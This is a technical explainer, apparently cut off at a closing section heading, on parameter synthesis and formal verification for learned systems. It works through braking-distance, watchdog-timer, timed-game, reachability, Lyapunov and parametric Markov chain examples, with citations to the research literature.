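# Parameter synthesis for safety properties of learned systems

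## What parameter synthesis computes and which settings it could bound

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer writes a *formal model*, a mathematical description of the system, and a program either proves that the model meets the requirement or finds a case that violates it. Usually every constant in the model has a fixed value. Parameter synthesis leaves some constants open and computes the values for which the requirement holds. Much of its literature concerns circuits, real-time systems and trains, but a system that contains a neural network also has constants to choose, and researchers have begun to treat even the network's weights as open constants.

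### From one value to all the safe ones

A car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears 40 m ahead. The car's perception network, a neural network that picks out objects in camera images, takes t seconds to report it. The car then brakes at 6 m/s², i.e. it loses 6 m/s of speed every second. During the delay it covers v·t metres. Braking to a standstill takes v/6 seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/12 metres. So the car stops in time if

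v·t + v²/12 < 40.

Suppose the speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the network takes 1 s. The car needs 15 + 18.75 = 33.75 m, and the check succeeds. That is ordinary verification: constants go in, a yes or a no comes out. If the engineer then installs a larger network that takes 1.3 s, the check has to run again. Solving for t instead gives

t < 40/v − v/12,

which at 15 m/s comes to about 1.42 s. One calculation has dealt with every network the engineer might install, at least as far as its delay goes.

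André's lecture course on timed automata (state machines with clocks), *Formal verification* (2024), gives several reasons for leaving constants unspecified. Some delays are unknown at design time or change later. An engineer may want to know how far a constant can vary before something fails, or whether a design that works with a value of 8 still works with 7.99. Leaving constants unspecified also avoids repeating a long verification each time one value changes.

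Another reason is that the safe values may not appear in the documents an engineer works from. Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, started from the official specification of that standard and derived the constraints its free parameters must satisfy for trains never to collide. The specification did not state these constraints.

Software can also do the algebra. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, built a program that takes a model with blanks where the safety conditions should be and fills them in. One of their models is a train at position p that must not pass a point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller may go as long as T seconds between decisions. The program found that the train may accelerate only while

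e − p > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/2B.

With A = 0, B = 6 and 40 m to go, this is the car's braking condition. If the car is still accelerating at 2 m/s² while the network runs, the extra terms reduce the permitted delay at 15 m/s from about 1.42 s to just under 1 s.

### The terms

A *parameter* is a constant that a model or system leaves open until someone gives it a value, before or during use. A *setting* is a parameter that an engineer or operator of a learned system can adjust. The delay t is a setting, because a smaller network or a faster chip shortens it. The braking rate b is a parameter but not a setting, because it depends on tyres and weather and the engineer cannot adjust it. Platzer and Quesel make much the same distinction between external parameters of a train and internal design parameters of its controller. One good value is enough for a setting, but the requirement has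 to hold for every value that a parameter outside the engineer's control might take.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, define it as a set of histories of the model. Their safety specification for a set of states X contains exactly the histories that never leave X. For the car, X is every position short of the obstacle. When the model involves chance, they require the history to fall inside the specification with at least a given probability. A *safety property* is a specification that the system never reaches a bad state, or reaches one with at most a stated probability.

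A *safe region* is a set of parameter values that all satisfy the specification. If both v and t are open, the car's largest safe region is everything below the curve t = 40/v − v/12. A *certificate* is the proof or statistical statement that supports the claim that the specification holds, either for one value or for a region.

A method for finding safe parameter values is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe value safe, and *complete* if it recognises every safe one. The terms come from logic, where Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, explains them as "everything we prove is true" and "we can prove everything that is true". An incomplete method might approve delays only up to 1.1 s when longer ones are also safe, so the engineer buys a faster chip than the car needs. An unsound method might approve an unsafe delay of 1.6 s. Occasionally a result is both sound and complete.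 For example, Platzer proves that a car at distance m − x from a stoplight can stay behind it by braking at once *if and only if* v² ≤ 2b(m − x), so the formula describes exactly the states from which the car can stop in time.

### Three questions about a parameter space

The parameter space is the set of all parameter values under consideration. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), a survey of models whose steps are probabilistic, distinguishes the problems one can pose about this space.

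Feasibility is the problem of deciding whether any parameter value satisfies the safety property. At 15 m/s, t = 1 s does. At 22 m/s, no value does, because braking alone takes 40.3 m, which is too far even if the network responds instantly.

*Region verification* checks whether all values in a given region work. For delays up to 1 s and speeds from 10 to 15 m/s, the stopping distance is longest at 1 s and 15 m/s, because it grows with both quantities. The car needs 33.75 m there, so the whole region is safe. If the region is extended to delays of 1.5 s, the longest stopping distance is 41.25 m. The region then contains both safe and unsafe values, and Jansen and colleagues would label it inconclusive.

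*Which values work?* Here the task is to divide the space into safe and unsafe parts. An exact answer is a formula like the curve above. When no usable formula exists, a program can approximate the answer by testing regions and splitting those that give no verdict, a procedure that *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) describes in its simplest form as cutting the region along each dimension. Applied to the car, with delays from 0 to 2 s and speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, two rounds of halving give this:

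| Speed (m/s) | 0–0.5 s | 0.5–1 s | 1–1.5 s | 1.5–2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12.5 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 12.5–15 | safe | safe | undecided | undecided |
| 15–17.5 | safe | undecided | undecided | unsafe |
| 17.5–20 | undecided | undecided | unsafe | unsafe |

Ten of the sixteen cells have a verdict. Further rounds shrink the undecided strip along the curve but never remove it, since no finite set of rectangles fits a curve exactly. The procedure is sound at every stage but never complete, so the user sets in advance how much of the space may stay undecided. In one of the survey's examples, a die simulated with two biased coins, the procedure stops once the safe and unsafe parts cover 95% of the space.

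The field uses the word "synthesis" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Mallik and Žikelić keep it for the third question and call the second one verification. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, use it for the first. One of their systems is a simulated quadrotor with six open parameters: two masses, two dimensions of the frame and two controller gains. It must stay below 1.4 m, stay above 0.9 m after the first second, and keep its vertical speed within 0.1 m/s from the third second on. An optimiser looks for parameter values that meet this specification on a finite sample of starting states. A separate computation then bounds every state the quadrotor could enter from any start in a given box, and checks the specification against that bound. If the check succeeds, it proves that the specification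 holds for every start in the box, which is much stronger than passing on samples. But the proof covers only those six values, so it no longer applies if someone changes a gain slightly. Beaudin and colleagues accept that limit so that they can handle more parameters. They note that methods that compute whole regions cope badly as the number of parameters grows, while theirs handled as many as eighteen.

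### The same sum on a wet road

Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives 20 m of braking for an average family car at 60 km/h on a dry road, which works out to a deceleration of nearly 7 m/s². A figure of 6 m/s² is therefore mildly cautious for a dry road.

If rain cuts the braking rate to 4 m/s², the braking term becomes v²/8. The car then needs 28.1 m to brake from 15 m/s, and the limit on the delay falls from about 1.42 s to about 0.79 s. A network that takes 1 s is inside the safe region on the dry road but outside it on the wet one, even though the network hasn't changed. The algebra is correct in both cases, but the first model's braking rate is too high for a wet road.

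The car may decelerate at less than 4 m/s² on a wet road. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* tells British drivers to expect stopping distances in the wet to be at least double those in the dry. This advice presumably includes some margin, but if the braking distance alone doubles, the deceleration is 3 m/s², braking takes 37.5 m, and the network has a sixth of a second.

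An engineer can respond by leaving b open too. The condition becomes t < 40/v − v/(2b), and if b may lie anywhere between 4 and 6, the delay at 15 m/s must be below 0.79 s, the limit for the worst case, b = 4. The result is a *safe operating envelope*, meaning a safe region together with the conditions under which it was derived. The engineer can also keep b as a symbol in the proof and estimate its value on the road. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a train with a guaranteed minimum braking rate, where bounds inferred from observations during the run can justify less caution than that minimum would.

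### Settings of a learned system

*Time limits* are the easiest case. As in the car example, the setting appears directly in the model, and synthesis produces a formula. *Controller gains*, the constants that set how strongly a controller corrects an error, are almost as easy to handle because they appear in the equations of motion. Beaudin and colleagues chose two gains together with the quadrotor's masses. If the controller is a neural network, there may be no gain to tune. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead uses a control envelope, a rule that always allows full braking and allows other accelerations only under stated constraints. The network can then learn any driving style, provided a proof shows that it stays within the envelope.

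Parameter synthesis could also bound the *tolerated error rate*, which is how often the network may be wrong while the system stays safe. Suppose the car's camera delivers a result every 0.1 s, the car brakes at the first detection, and the network misses the obstacle in any one frame with probability q. On the dry road at 15 m/s, it has 14 chances to detect the obstacle before the limit passes, but only 7 on the wet road (at 4 m/s²). If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of missing every time would be q¹⁴ or q⁷. Keeping that below one in a million allows q up to about 0.37 in the dry and about 0.14 in the wet. These bounds depend heavily on the independence assumption. An obstacle that the network misses in one frame looks almost the same 0.1 s later, and if the network misses it either in every frame or in none, the tolerable q is one in a million. An analyst can model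 such dependence with a Markov chain, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities. Jansen and colleagues open their survey with a similar hardware problem, finding which failure rates of individual gates keep a circuit's failure probability below 3/10.

*Decision thresholds* are harder to bound. A perception network typically gives each candidate object a score, and the car acts on scores above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off delays or prevents braking, and lowering it makes the car brake for shadows. No equation links the cut-off to t or q, because the relationship depends on the network and on what the camera sees. In practice, an engineer has to measure it.

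A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and most proofs about networks hold them fixed. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for example, the verification problem is to show that a given network's output has some property for every input in a given set. Parameter synthesis lets the weights vary as well as the inputs. It produces a certified weight region, which is a set of we ​ight settings around those of a trained network that all meet the specification. *SafeAdapt* (2026) computes such a region and then forces later training to stay inside it.

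*Text-generation settings* for language models include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, and limits on which words the model can choose from. The third question makes sense for these settings. For example, for which temperatures does a model produce a forbidden kind of text less than once in a thousand replies? The formal model is harder to specify. Without one, we need statistical testing to answer the question, and the resulting certificate applies to a population of prompts and has some chance of being wrong.

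### What a certificate rests on

A certificate for any of these settings depends on four things.

The specification requires the car to stop short of the obstacle, and a car that never moves meets it. Platzer makes the same point about controllers, and proves separately that his car can get past any given point. A detection cut-off so low that the car brakes at every shadow would also meet the specification, which ignores the effect on drivers behind.

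A formal model can rule out the situations that matter. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) analyses models whose assumptions are so strong that nothing ever challenges the controller, so a faulty one may be proved safe. In the car example, if the model assumes that obstacles always appear at least 100 m away, a network that takes five seconds to respond is provably safe at 15 m/s.

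**The calculation** is the only one of the four supports that mathematics can secure by itself. The method has to be sound, and so does every step, including the rounding. The exact limit on a dry road is 1.41666… s, which I rounded to 1.42 s above, and a network that takes exactly 1.42 s stops the car 5 cm too far. Platzer remarks that sound reasoning about systems of this kind is surprisingly hard to achieve, so he builds every proof from a small number of elementary rules, which need checking only once.

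**The model must match the running system.** On the wet road it did not, because the model assumed braking at 6 m/s² and the car could no longer brake that hard. Platzer and Quesel warn that results proved for ideal motion often cease to hold for real motion, and they extend their train proofs to cover disturbances such as wind and friction. For a learned system, the hardest term to bound is usually t, the time the network takes to report an obstacle. Braking rates vary within limits that physicists and tyre makers understand fairly well, but t depends on what the obstacle looks like. A network that needs 0.3 s to report a pedestrian in daylight may need several more frames at dusk, or may never report the pedestrian, in which case t has no value to put into the formula.

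## Proofs about timing and physical motion

If the network never produces an output, the braking formula has no value for t, so engineers usually limit the wait. A *watchdog* is a timer that starts when an image arrives. If the network has produced no output after w milliseconds, the watchdog hands control to a simpler backup, for example a radar system that brakes for anything solid ahead. Suppose a working network produces its output within b = 80 ms, the backup needs 120 ms, and the brakes must receive a command within 300 ms of the image. The watchdog interrupts a network that was about to produce an output if w is too short, and starts the backup too late if w is too long.

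### A timer with an unknown constant

A few lines of arithmetic would settle this case, but real systems run many such timers side by side, and the number of possible event orders grows quickly. *Parametric Real-time Reasoning* (Alur, Henzinger and Vardi, 1993) introduced the *parametric timed automaton* to describe such systems. The automaton has a finite number of states and a set of clocks that advance at the same rate. A transition between states can have a *guard*, a comparison that must hold when the transition occurs, and can reset clocks to zero. A state can have an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system stays there. Guards and invariants may compare a clock with an unknown constant, called a parameter. In the version used in *Linear Parametric Model Checking of Timed Automata* (Hune, Romijn and colleagues, 2001), a clock can be compared with any sum of parameters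 with whole-number coefficients, such as 2p + q + 5, but not with a product of parameters.

The watchdog needs two clocks. Clock x runs from the arrival of the image, and y from the start of the backup.

| State | Invariant | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Working | x ≤ 80 and x ≤ w | to Done at any time; to False alarm when x = w |
| Hung | x ≤ w | to Backup when x = w, setting y to 0 |
| Backup | y ≤ 120 | to Done when y = 120; to Late when x > 300 |

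The system starts in Working or in Hung, and the specification is that it never enters False alarm or Late.

No program can try every w and every moment at which the network might answer, since there are infinitely many of both. Instead it handles *zones*, sets of clock and parameter values that linear inequalities describe, and follows each zone through the transitions. From Working, a false alarm requires x = w while x ≤ 80 still holds, and some x satisfies both exactly when w ≤ 80. From Hung, the system enters Backup with x = w and y = 0. Both clocks then advance together, so x − y = w, with y somewhere between 0 and 120. The system is late if w + y > 300, and some permitted y makes that true exactly when w > 180. Once the program has eliminated the clocks, it is left with two sets of bad values, w ≤ 80 and w > 180. The safe region is what remains:

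80 < w ≤ 180.

A watchdog timeout of exactly 80 ms is unsafe because the network may also answer at 80 ms, and in the model the alarm can then come first. If the network's maximum response time b, the backup time c and the deadline D are also left as parameters, the same steps give b < w ≤ D − c for the timeout w. A safe timeout therefore exists only if b + c < D.

The automaton represents the network only by the number 80, a figure in milliseconds that comes from measurement and has not been proved. An engineer may have timed the network on 100,000 images and found that the slowest took 80 ms. The next image can still take 95 ms if the processor gets hot and lowers its clock speed, or if another program is running on the same chip.

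The system still meets its deadline if the network exceeds its measured time limit. If the network sometimes takes 95 ms and w is 90, the watchdog interrupts a healthy network, but the backup still finishes after 210 ms. An engineer who trusts the backup's timing more than the network's should therefore set w near the top of the region. At w = 170, the network can exceed its measured limit by almost 90 ms before a false alarm occurs. Neither time limit ensures that the network's answer is correct. A network that reports a clear road after 30 ms, with a pedestrian in front of the car, satisfies every condition in the model. Such perception errors need a separate model.

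### Searches that may never end

Suppose the watchdog restarts the network as often as necessary instead of calling a backup. Each restart sets x to zero, while a third clock z keeps running from the arrival of the image. After n restarts, z − x = n·w. If w is fixed at 50 ms, a tool can stop after about six restarts, because the model compares z only with 300 ms and all larger values are equivalent. If w is left as a parameter, the tool generates the zones z − x = w, 2w, 3w and so on. None of them lies inside an earlier one, because a small enough w always allows another restart before z reaches 300 ms, so the search does not end. If the engineer adds the condition w ≥ 1 ms, it ends after about 300 restarts.

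That remedy does not work in general. Alur and colleagues studied whether any parameter value lets a parametric timed automaton reach a given state. They proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every such automaton and always stop. Bundala and Ouaknine recount in *Advances in Parametric Real-Time Reasoning* that the question is already undecidable when three clocks are compared with parameters, but decidable when only one is. In *What's decidable about parametric timed automata?*, André (2017) concluded that every non-trivial problem studied in 25 years of research was undecidable for the general class. Restricting the parameters' range or number does not generally help.

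The original watchdog avoids this problem because x is the only clock compared with w. *Parameter Synthesis Problems for Parametric Timed Automata* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an algorithm that computes the exact region, in whole time units, for automata with one parameter, one clock compared with it, and any number of other clocks.

For everything else, the user has to decide how long to wait and how to interpret an unfinished run. A tool that checks a safety property collects unsafe parameter values and, when it finishes, returns all the others as safe. If the user stops it early, the values it has collected are unsafe, but it has not shown any value to be safe. In the watchdog example, if the user stops the run after the false-alarm path, the tool has excluded only w ≤ 80. Treating all larger values as safe would mean approving w = 250 without proof.

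Hune and colleagues tried to find safe time limits for Fischer's protocol, which keeps two processes from entering a critical section of code at the same time. A process that finds a shared variable free writes its own number there, waits, and enters only if its number is still there. The protocol works if and only if the longest possible read or write takes no longer than the shortest wait. With all four time limits left as parameters, the team's prototype had not finished after 20 hours, and its lists of constraints were still growing.

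Fischer's protocol can be modelled as a lower bound/upper bound (L/U) automaton, in which each parameter serves only as a lower bound on clocks or only as an upper bound. Raising a lower bound or reducing an upper bound can only remove possible behaviour, so a safety property that holds for one set of values still holds after any such change. It is also decidable whether any parameter values let the system reach a bad state. If the system cannot reach that state with every lower bound set to zero and every upper bound set to infinity, it cannot reach it with any other values. This check involves no parameters and always terminates. For Fischer's protocol, these rules eliminated most of the parameters, and the one remaining parametric run took two seconds.

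The watchdog is not an L/U automaton, because x = w uses w as both a lower and an upper bound. But real timers are slightly inexact. If the alarm goes off at some moment between l and u, then l is only a lower bound and u is only an upper bound. A single check without parameters, with l = 81 and u = 180, succeeds. Every narrower pair is therefore safe too, including l = u = w for each w from 81 to 180, which is nearly the whole region.

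The decidability theorem covers only whether a bad state is reachable for some parameter value, and finding the full safe region of an L/U automaton can still be hard. Dai and colleagues give an exact procedure for when the parameters are all lower bounds or all upper bounds and only one clock is compared with them. When the parameters include both kinds of bound, they learn the boundary of the safe region with a support vector machine, a classifier trained on examples.

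### Growing a region around one value

The *inverse method* starts from a parameter value that the engineer already trusts and looks for others under which the system behaves in the same way. If the trusted value is w = 100, the search proceeds as before, but whenever it reaches a zone that excludes w = 100, it adds a condition that rules the zone out. A false alarm can occur only if w ≤ 80, so the method adds w > 80. Lateness can occur only if w > 180, so it adds w ≤ 180. The result here is the complete safe region, but in other cases the method may return only part of it.

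Dai and colleagues describe the guarantee as time-abstract equivalence. For any two values in the result, the same events can happen in the same order, though their timing may differ. The guarantee doesn't ensure that this behaviour is safe. Starting from w = 200, the method would return w > 180, and the backup can be late at every value in that region. The engineer therefore has to verify the starting value first, with one ordinary check.

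Researchers first wrote the tool IMITATOR for this method, and it now supports many kinds of synthesis for parametric timed automata. The user gives it the clocks, the parameters, a set of automata that run in parallel, and a property, and it returns a constraint on the parameters. It stores its zones as convex polyhedra (shapes with flat faces and no dents), with one dimension for each clock and each parameter.

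### Games against the environment

The engineer decided in advance that the watchdog would call the backup at time w. A *parametric timed game* leaves the reaction open, along with the parameter values. It divides the transitions between a controller and an environment, and IMITATOR computes the parameter values for which the controller can reach a goal whatever the environment does. In *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games*, Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues (2025) extended IMITATOR to also produce the controller, as another parametric timed automaton.

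Their strategies give an interval in which to act. An older tool, UPPAAL Tiga, could produce a strategy that requires a controller to act as soon as a clock exceeds 1, which is impossible because there is no first moment after 1. Similarly, the watchdog has no smallest safe setting, because its safe settings begin just above 80 ms and exclude 80 ms itself.

The test case is a production cell. A conveyor belt brings plates to a two-armed robot, which feeds them into a press and then moves them to a second belt. The controller loses if two plates are in the buffer zone at once. The only parameter is the minimum wait between plates. Within fixed limits, the environment controls when plates arrive and how fast the arms move. IMITATOR found the parameter region in 0.05 s for one plate. For four plates it took 60 s, or 149 s when it also computed a strategy. Turning the strategy into a controller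 added about 3 s, as did a separate check that the controller always reaches the goal.

An unfinished run is more useful here than it was for safety. The algorithm adds a parameter value only after establishing that the controller can win with it, so the values found so far are correct, even if the set is incomplete.

A year later, *State-Space Abstractions for Parametric Timed Games* (Dahlsen-Jensen, Petrucci and van de Pol, 2026) reduced the number of zones. One technique merges two zones whenever their union is convex. Another replaces all zones at a state with one larger shape, such as an octagonal hull, whose faces may run only in certain directions. Enlarging zones would normally sacrifice completeness, because the larger shape can include bad states that the system never enters. Here, the program uses the enlarged zones only to decide where to search. It still uses the exact guards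 to calculate which values win, and the authors prove that this calculation converges to the same set of parameter values. The table compares run times in seconds for the production cell under these techniques and under the earlier technique of dropping a zone that lies inside another.

| Plates | Dropping contained zones | Merging | Octagonal hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
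| 3 | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 2.31 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 111 | 6.14 | 13.8 |

These are large gains, but the systems are small. In the other example, a scheduler grants transmission slots to networked devices while an adversary delays the devices, and three time constants are open. With four devices and a congestion limit of three, only the octagonal hull finished, in 334 s. With a limit of four, none of the ten variants finished within the 20 minutes allowed. Run times are also hard to predict. The convex hull variant ran out of time on four plates but solved five in 453 s.

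### From clocks to motion

A *hybrid automaton* extends the timed automaton to quantities that, unlike clocks, don't always change at the same rate, such as a car's position and speed. Each state has its own equations of motion. The braking car has one state in which its speed is constant while the network runs, and another in which its speed falls by 6 m/s every second. Polyhedra can still describe the zones exactly as long as every quantity changes at a constant rate within each state. However, Hune and colleagues reported in 2001 that HyTech, a tool for hybrid automata, had worked on relatively small examples such as a railway gate but could not handle larger ones such as theirs.

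Removing bad values in batches can reduce the work. The program searches for a run that ends in a bad state, works out all parameter values for which a run of that shape is possible, and discards them together. In the watchdog example, it might first find a false alarm at w = 50 and discard everything up to 80, then find a late backup at w = 250 and discard everything above 180. A third search finds no bad run, so the remaining values are safe. Dai and colleagues cite an adaptation of this idea, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, that uses linear programming and returns an under-approximation of the safe set. It is sound but not complete, because it may also discard some good values.

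Position follows a curve under braking, and no polyhedron matches a curve exactly. The program then has to enclose the *reachable set*, all states the system can enter from given starting states within a given time, in a somewhat larger shape. If this enclosure contains no bad state, the system is safe. Otherwise, the system may still be safe, and the program has to try again with a tighter enclosure.

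A finite calculation can bound a nonlinear formula, such as the stopping distance v·t + v²/12, over a whole box of values. Within the box, a polynomial lies between the smallest and the largest of its *Bernstein coefficients*, a short list of numbers that a program can compute from the polynomial and the box. For speeds from 10 to 15 m/s and delays up to 1 s, the coefficients are 8.3, 12.5, 18.75, 18.3, 25 and 33.75. All six are below 40 m, so every combination in the box is safe, and the proof does not require knowing beforehand that the distance grows with both speed and delay.

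Some of the region-computing methods that Beaudin and colleagues contrast with their own use such bounds. These methods cope badly with many parameters, perhaps partly because the number of coefficients grows so quickly. A polynomial of degree two in each of six parameters has 3⁶ = 729 coefficients, and one with eighteen parameters has about 387 million.

### Search first, prove afterwards

Beaudin and colleagues, who give up the region to handle more parameters, state requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as h ≤ 1.4, where h is the height of their quadrotor. An engineer can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and require that they hold throughout a stated interval or at some point in it. Each requirement has a *robustness*, a number that is negative when a run violates the requirement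 and otherwise measures the margin. Suppose a flight peaks at 1.32 m, never drops below 0.93 m after the first second, and has a vertical speed of at most 0.04 m/s from the third second on. The limits are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1, so the margins are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.06, and the robustness is the smallest of them, 0.03.

The search begins with 128 random parameter vectors. For the quadrotor, the program simulates each one from 262,144 starting states and keeps the 16 vectors with the best worst case. It then adjusts these in small steps that raise the robustness, concentrating on the worst 5% of starts and on starts that failed earlier. Robustness is computed from minima and maxima, so it changes abruptly as the parameters move, and a plain search easily gets stuck. To help the search get past these abrupt changes, the researchers temporarily add a small neural network to the equations of motion,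 with a penalty on its size so that it shrinks as the search proceeds. The final proof uses the original equations without the network.

They tried three systems:

| System | Quantities in the state | Open parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a conventional controller | 12 | 6 |
| Gene regulatory network | 6 | 18 |
| Laub-Loomis model of enzyme activity | 7 | 14 |

Many searches failed. With 200 extra rounds of training, one of the twelve starting vectors for the gene network led to a solution, while all of them did for the enzyme model. One success is enough, however, and the best vector for each of the three systems passed the final proof. In the enzyme model, a standard benchmark, the usual constants let one concentration rise above 4.5. The new constants keep it below that limit and still let the system settle close to its usual equilibrium. Beaudin and colleagues do not report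 run times, so one cannot compare their method's speed with that of methods that compute regions.

The reachable set used in the proof covers every instant of a run, whereas during the search, the program checks each run only once per second. It therefore scores a five-second flight on about six instants, and a quadrotor could rise above 1.4 m between two of them and still score well.

The proof still holds for only one parameter vector, and four of the quadrotor's six parameters are masses and lengths. No workshop can build a frame with exactly the verified mass, so strictly speaking the certificate applies to no real quadrotor. The other two parameters are controller gains, which software can set to the verified values. A proof for even a tiny region of parameter values would solve the problem, and the same kind of tool could probably provide one. The reachability program already accepts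 a box of starting states, so an engineer could add each parameter to the state as a constant and let it start anywhere in a small interval. For the quadrotor, this would increase the number of state variables from 12 to 18 and loosen the bounds. Beaudin and colleagues do not take this step.

### A neural network in the loop

The quadrotor's controller was a simple formula with two gains. A neural controller is harder to analyse because its errors feed back into later steps. For example, a rule that adds u = −x/2 to an error x halves the error at every step. From any start between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.03 after five steps. If a network replaces the rule, and the analyst knows only that the size of u is at most half the largest possible error at that step, the analyst can guarantee only that the error is at most 1.5 after one step and 7.6 after five. The bound on u is correct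 but useless because it doesn't include the fact that the network pushes against the error. A better bound relates output to input. If u is always within 0.05 of −x/2, for instance, the error after one step is at most 0.55.

In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train a controller whose input includes the system's current parameters. These are quantities that change during a run and that sensors can measure, such as the mass of a rocket as it burns fuel. Nobody chooses them, so the controller has to work for every value and every permitted rate of change.

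Together with the controller they train a second network that represents a *Lyapunov function*. This is a quantity V, rather like stored energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V always falls fast enough along the system's path, the system must settle at the target. The design of the second network guarantees that V is zero and positive where it should be. What remains to check is that

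dV/dt ≤ −k·‖x‖²

for every state x in the region, every parameter value and every rate of change, where k is a fixed positive number. The rates enter this formula linearly, so it's enough to check their extreme combinations, of which there are eight when three parameters vary.

The two test systems are a pendulum whose motor delivers between 20% and 100% of its nominal effect and a quadrotor in a varying wind. For each, the researchers ran a search for the worst violations on a million points, and about 1% violated the condition by more than a small tolerance. They then simulated a million starts from inside the region they had estimated to be safe and another million from the wider operating range, and the system reached its target every time.

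The simulations are good evidence that the controllers work, but V is not yet a certificate, because a Lyapunov proof needs the condition to hold at every point and the search found violations. The search deliberately looked for bad points, so the 1% is not a share of the region. The simulations also tested each system under only one pattern of disturbance, while the guarantee would have to cover all permitted patterns. Niloy and colleagues call their evaluation empirical and explain that existing verifiers cannot directly handle the shape of their region, which depends on the worst parameter value at each state. Retraining the controller would change the condition, so even a proved V would need to be rechecked or repaired.

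An older technique, sum-of-squares programming, searches for Lyapunov functions by algebra. It gave a much smaller region on the pendulum. It could not handle the quadrotor because it requires the control inputs to enter the equations linearly.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, obtain proofs for a system in which the network is part of the physical model. The next state is the sum of a known formula and the output of a network that has learned what the formula leaves out. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states in which every state has a permitted control that keeps the system in the set at the next step, so the system can stay there for ever.

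The program starts with all permitted states as one box. It uses linear bounds on the network to look for a control that sends the whole box back into the set. If it finds none, it splits the box. It discards boxes that still fail at the smallest size, and repeats the process until nothing changes. A similar procedure identifies states from which no control can keep the system safe. Some boxes near the boundary stay undecided, as they did in the table of speeds and delays for the braking car.

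In one example, a car 2 m wide drives at 6 m/s in a lane 3.5 m wide. The computation took 3.8 s with steering limited to 5° either way and the smallest boxes. The other example steers a point through a turbulent flow learned by a network with three layers of 256 units. That computation took 80 s with 1,024 divisions along each axis and 34 minutes with 4,096. Both systems have only two state variables. A quadrotor has twelve, so even ten divisions per axis would make a trillion boxes.

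The result is a region of states, so it supports conclusions about a setting only indirectly. Ye and colleagues computed the lane-keeping set for steering limits of 5° and 10°. Any control available at 5° is also available at every larger limit, so the set for 5° remains a controlled invariant set at those limits. One computation therefore certifies a range of steering limits, for the same reason that one check can cover many parameter values in an L/U automaton.

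A neural controller could use such a set without anyone analysing its weights. Before each step, a filter would check whether the proposed control keeps the system inside the set and, if not, substitute one that does. This works only if the learned model predicts the next state correctly. In the lane-keeping example, a network replaces the equations of motion, and its mean squared error on fresh data was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the units are metres, the typical error is about 0.7 mm per step, roughly half the width of the smallest boxes. A car that the model places just inside the edge of the set may therefore be just outside it. Ye and colleagues leave handling such errors to future work.

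## Proofs about probabilities of failure

Timing models leave out perception errors. No perception network detects everything, so the specification has to bound how often it fails. The braking car had 14 camera frames to detect an obstacle on a dry road and 7 on a wet one. Its tolerable miss rate depended mostly on whether misses in successive frames were independent. An engineer who doesn't know whether they are independent can leave the degree of dependence as a parameter.

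Suppose the network misses the obstacle in the first frame with probability q and, after any miss, misses the next frame with probability r. It then misses all 14 frames with probability q·r¹³. The safe region is the set of pairs (q, r) that keep this probability below one in a million. With q = 0.1, r can be as high as about 0.41 on the dry road. On the wet road the probability is q·r⁶, so for the same q, r can only be as high as about 0.15. Setting r = q gives the earlier limit for independent misses, and r = 1 gives the one for a network that misses an obstacle in every frame or in none.

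### Chains with unknown probabilities

In a *Markov chain*, the probability of each step depends only on the current state. In a *parametric Markov chain*, some of these probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters, such as x, 1 − x or x² + 2y. Parameter values are admissible only if every probability lies between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of all steps from each state add up to 1.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate the calculations with a small chain that contains a loop. The chain could describe a sorting robot. A network recognises each parcel on a belt with probability x, and unrecognised parcels go to a reject bin. The gripper drops a recognised parcel back onto the belt with probability y, in which case the robot starts again.

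| State | Ways out |
|---|---|
| On the belt | to Recognised with probability x; to Rejected with probability 1 − x |
| Recognised | to Sorted with probability 1 − y; to On the belt with probability y |

Let p be the probability that a parcel on the belt ends up sorted, and g the same probability for a recognised parcel. Then

p = x·g and g = (1 − y) + y·p.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = x(1 − y) + xy·p, and therefore

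p = x(1 − y)/(1 − xy).

A formula like this, which gives the probability of reaching a target for all parameter values at once, is called a *solution function*. Its denominator comes from the loop. A parcel returns to the belt with probability xy in each round, so it is on the belt 1/(1 − xy) times on average.

Suppose the robot must sort at least 75% of parcels, and the network's test results put x between 0.8 and 0.9 while y lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The formula rises with x and falls with y, so the worst case is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2. There p = 0.64/0.84, or just over 0.76, so the whole region is safe. If x can fall to 0.7, the requirement fails however reliable the gripper is, because the robot cannot sort more parcels than the network recognises. Solving p ≥ 0.75 for x gives the boundary, x ≥ 3/(4 − y). If the gripper drops a fifth of its parcels, the network must recognise at least about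 79% of all parcels.

### The cost of an exact answer

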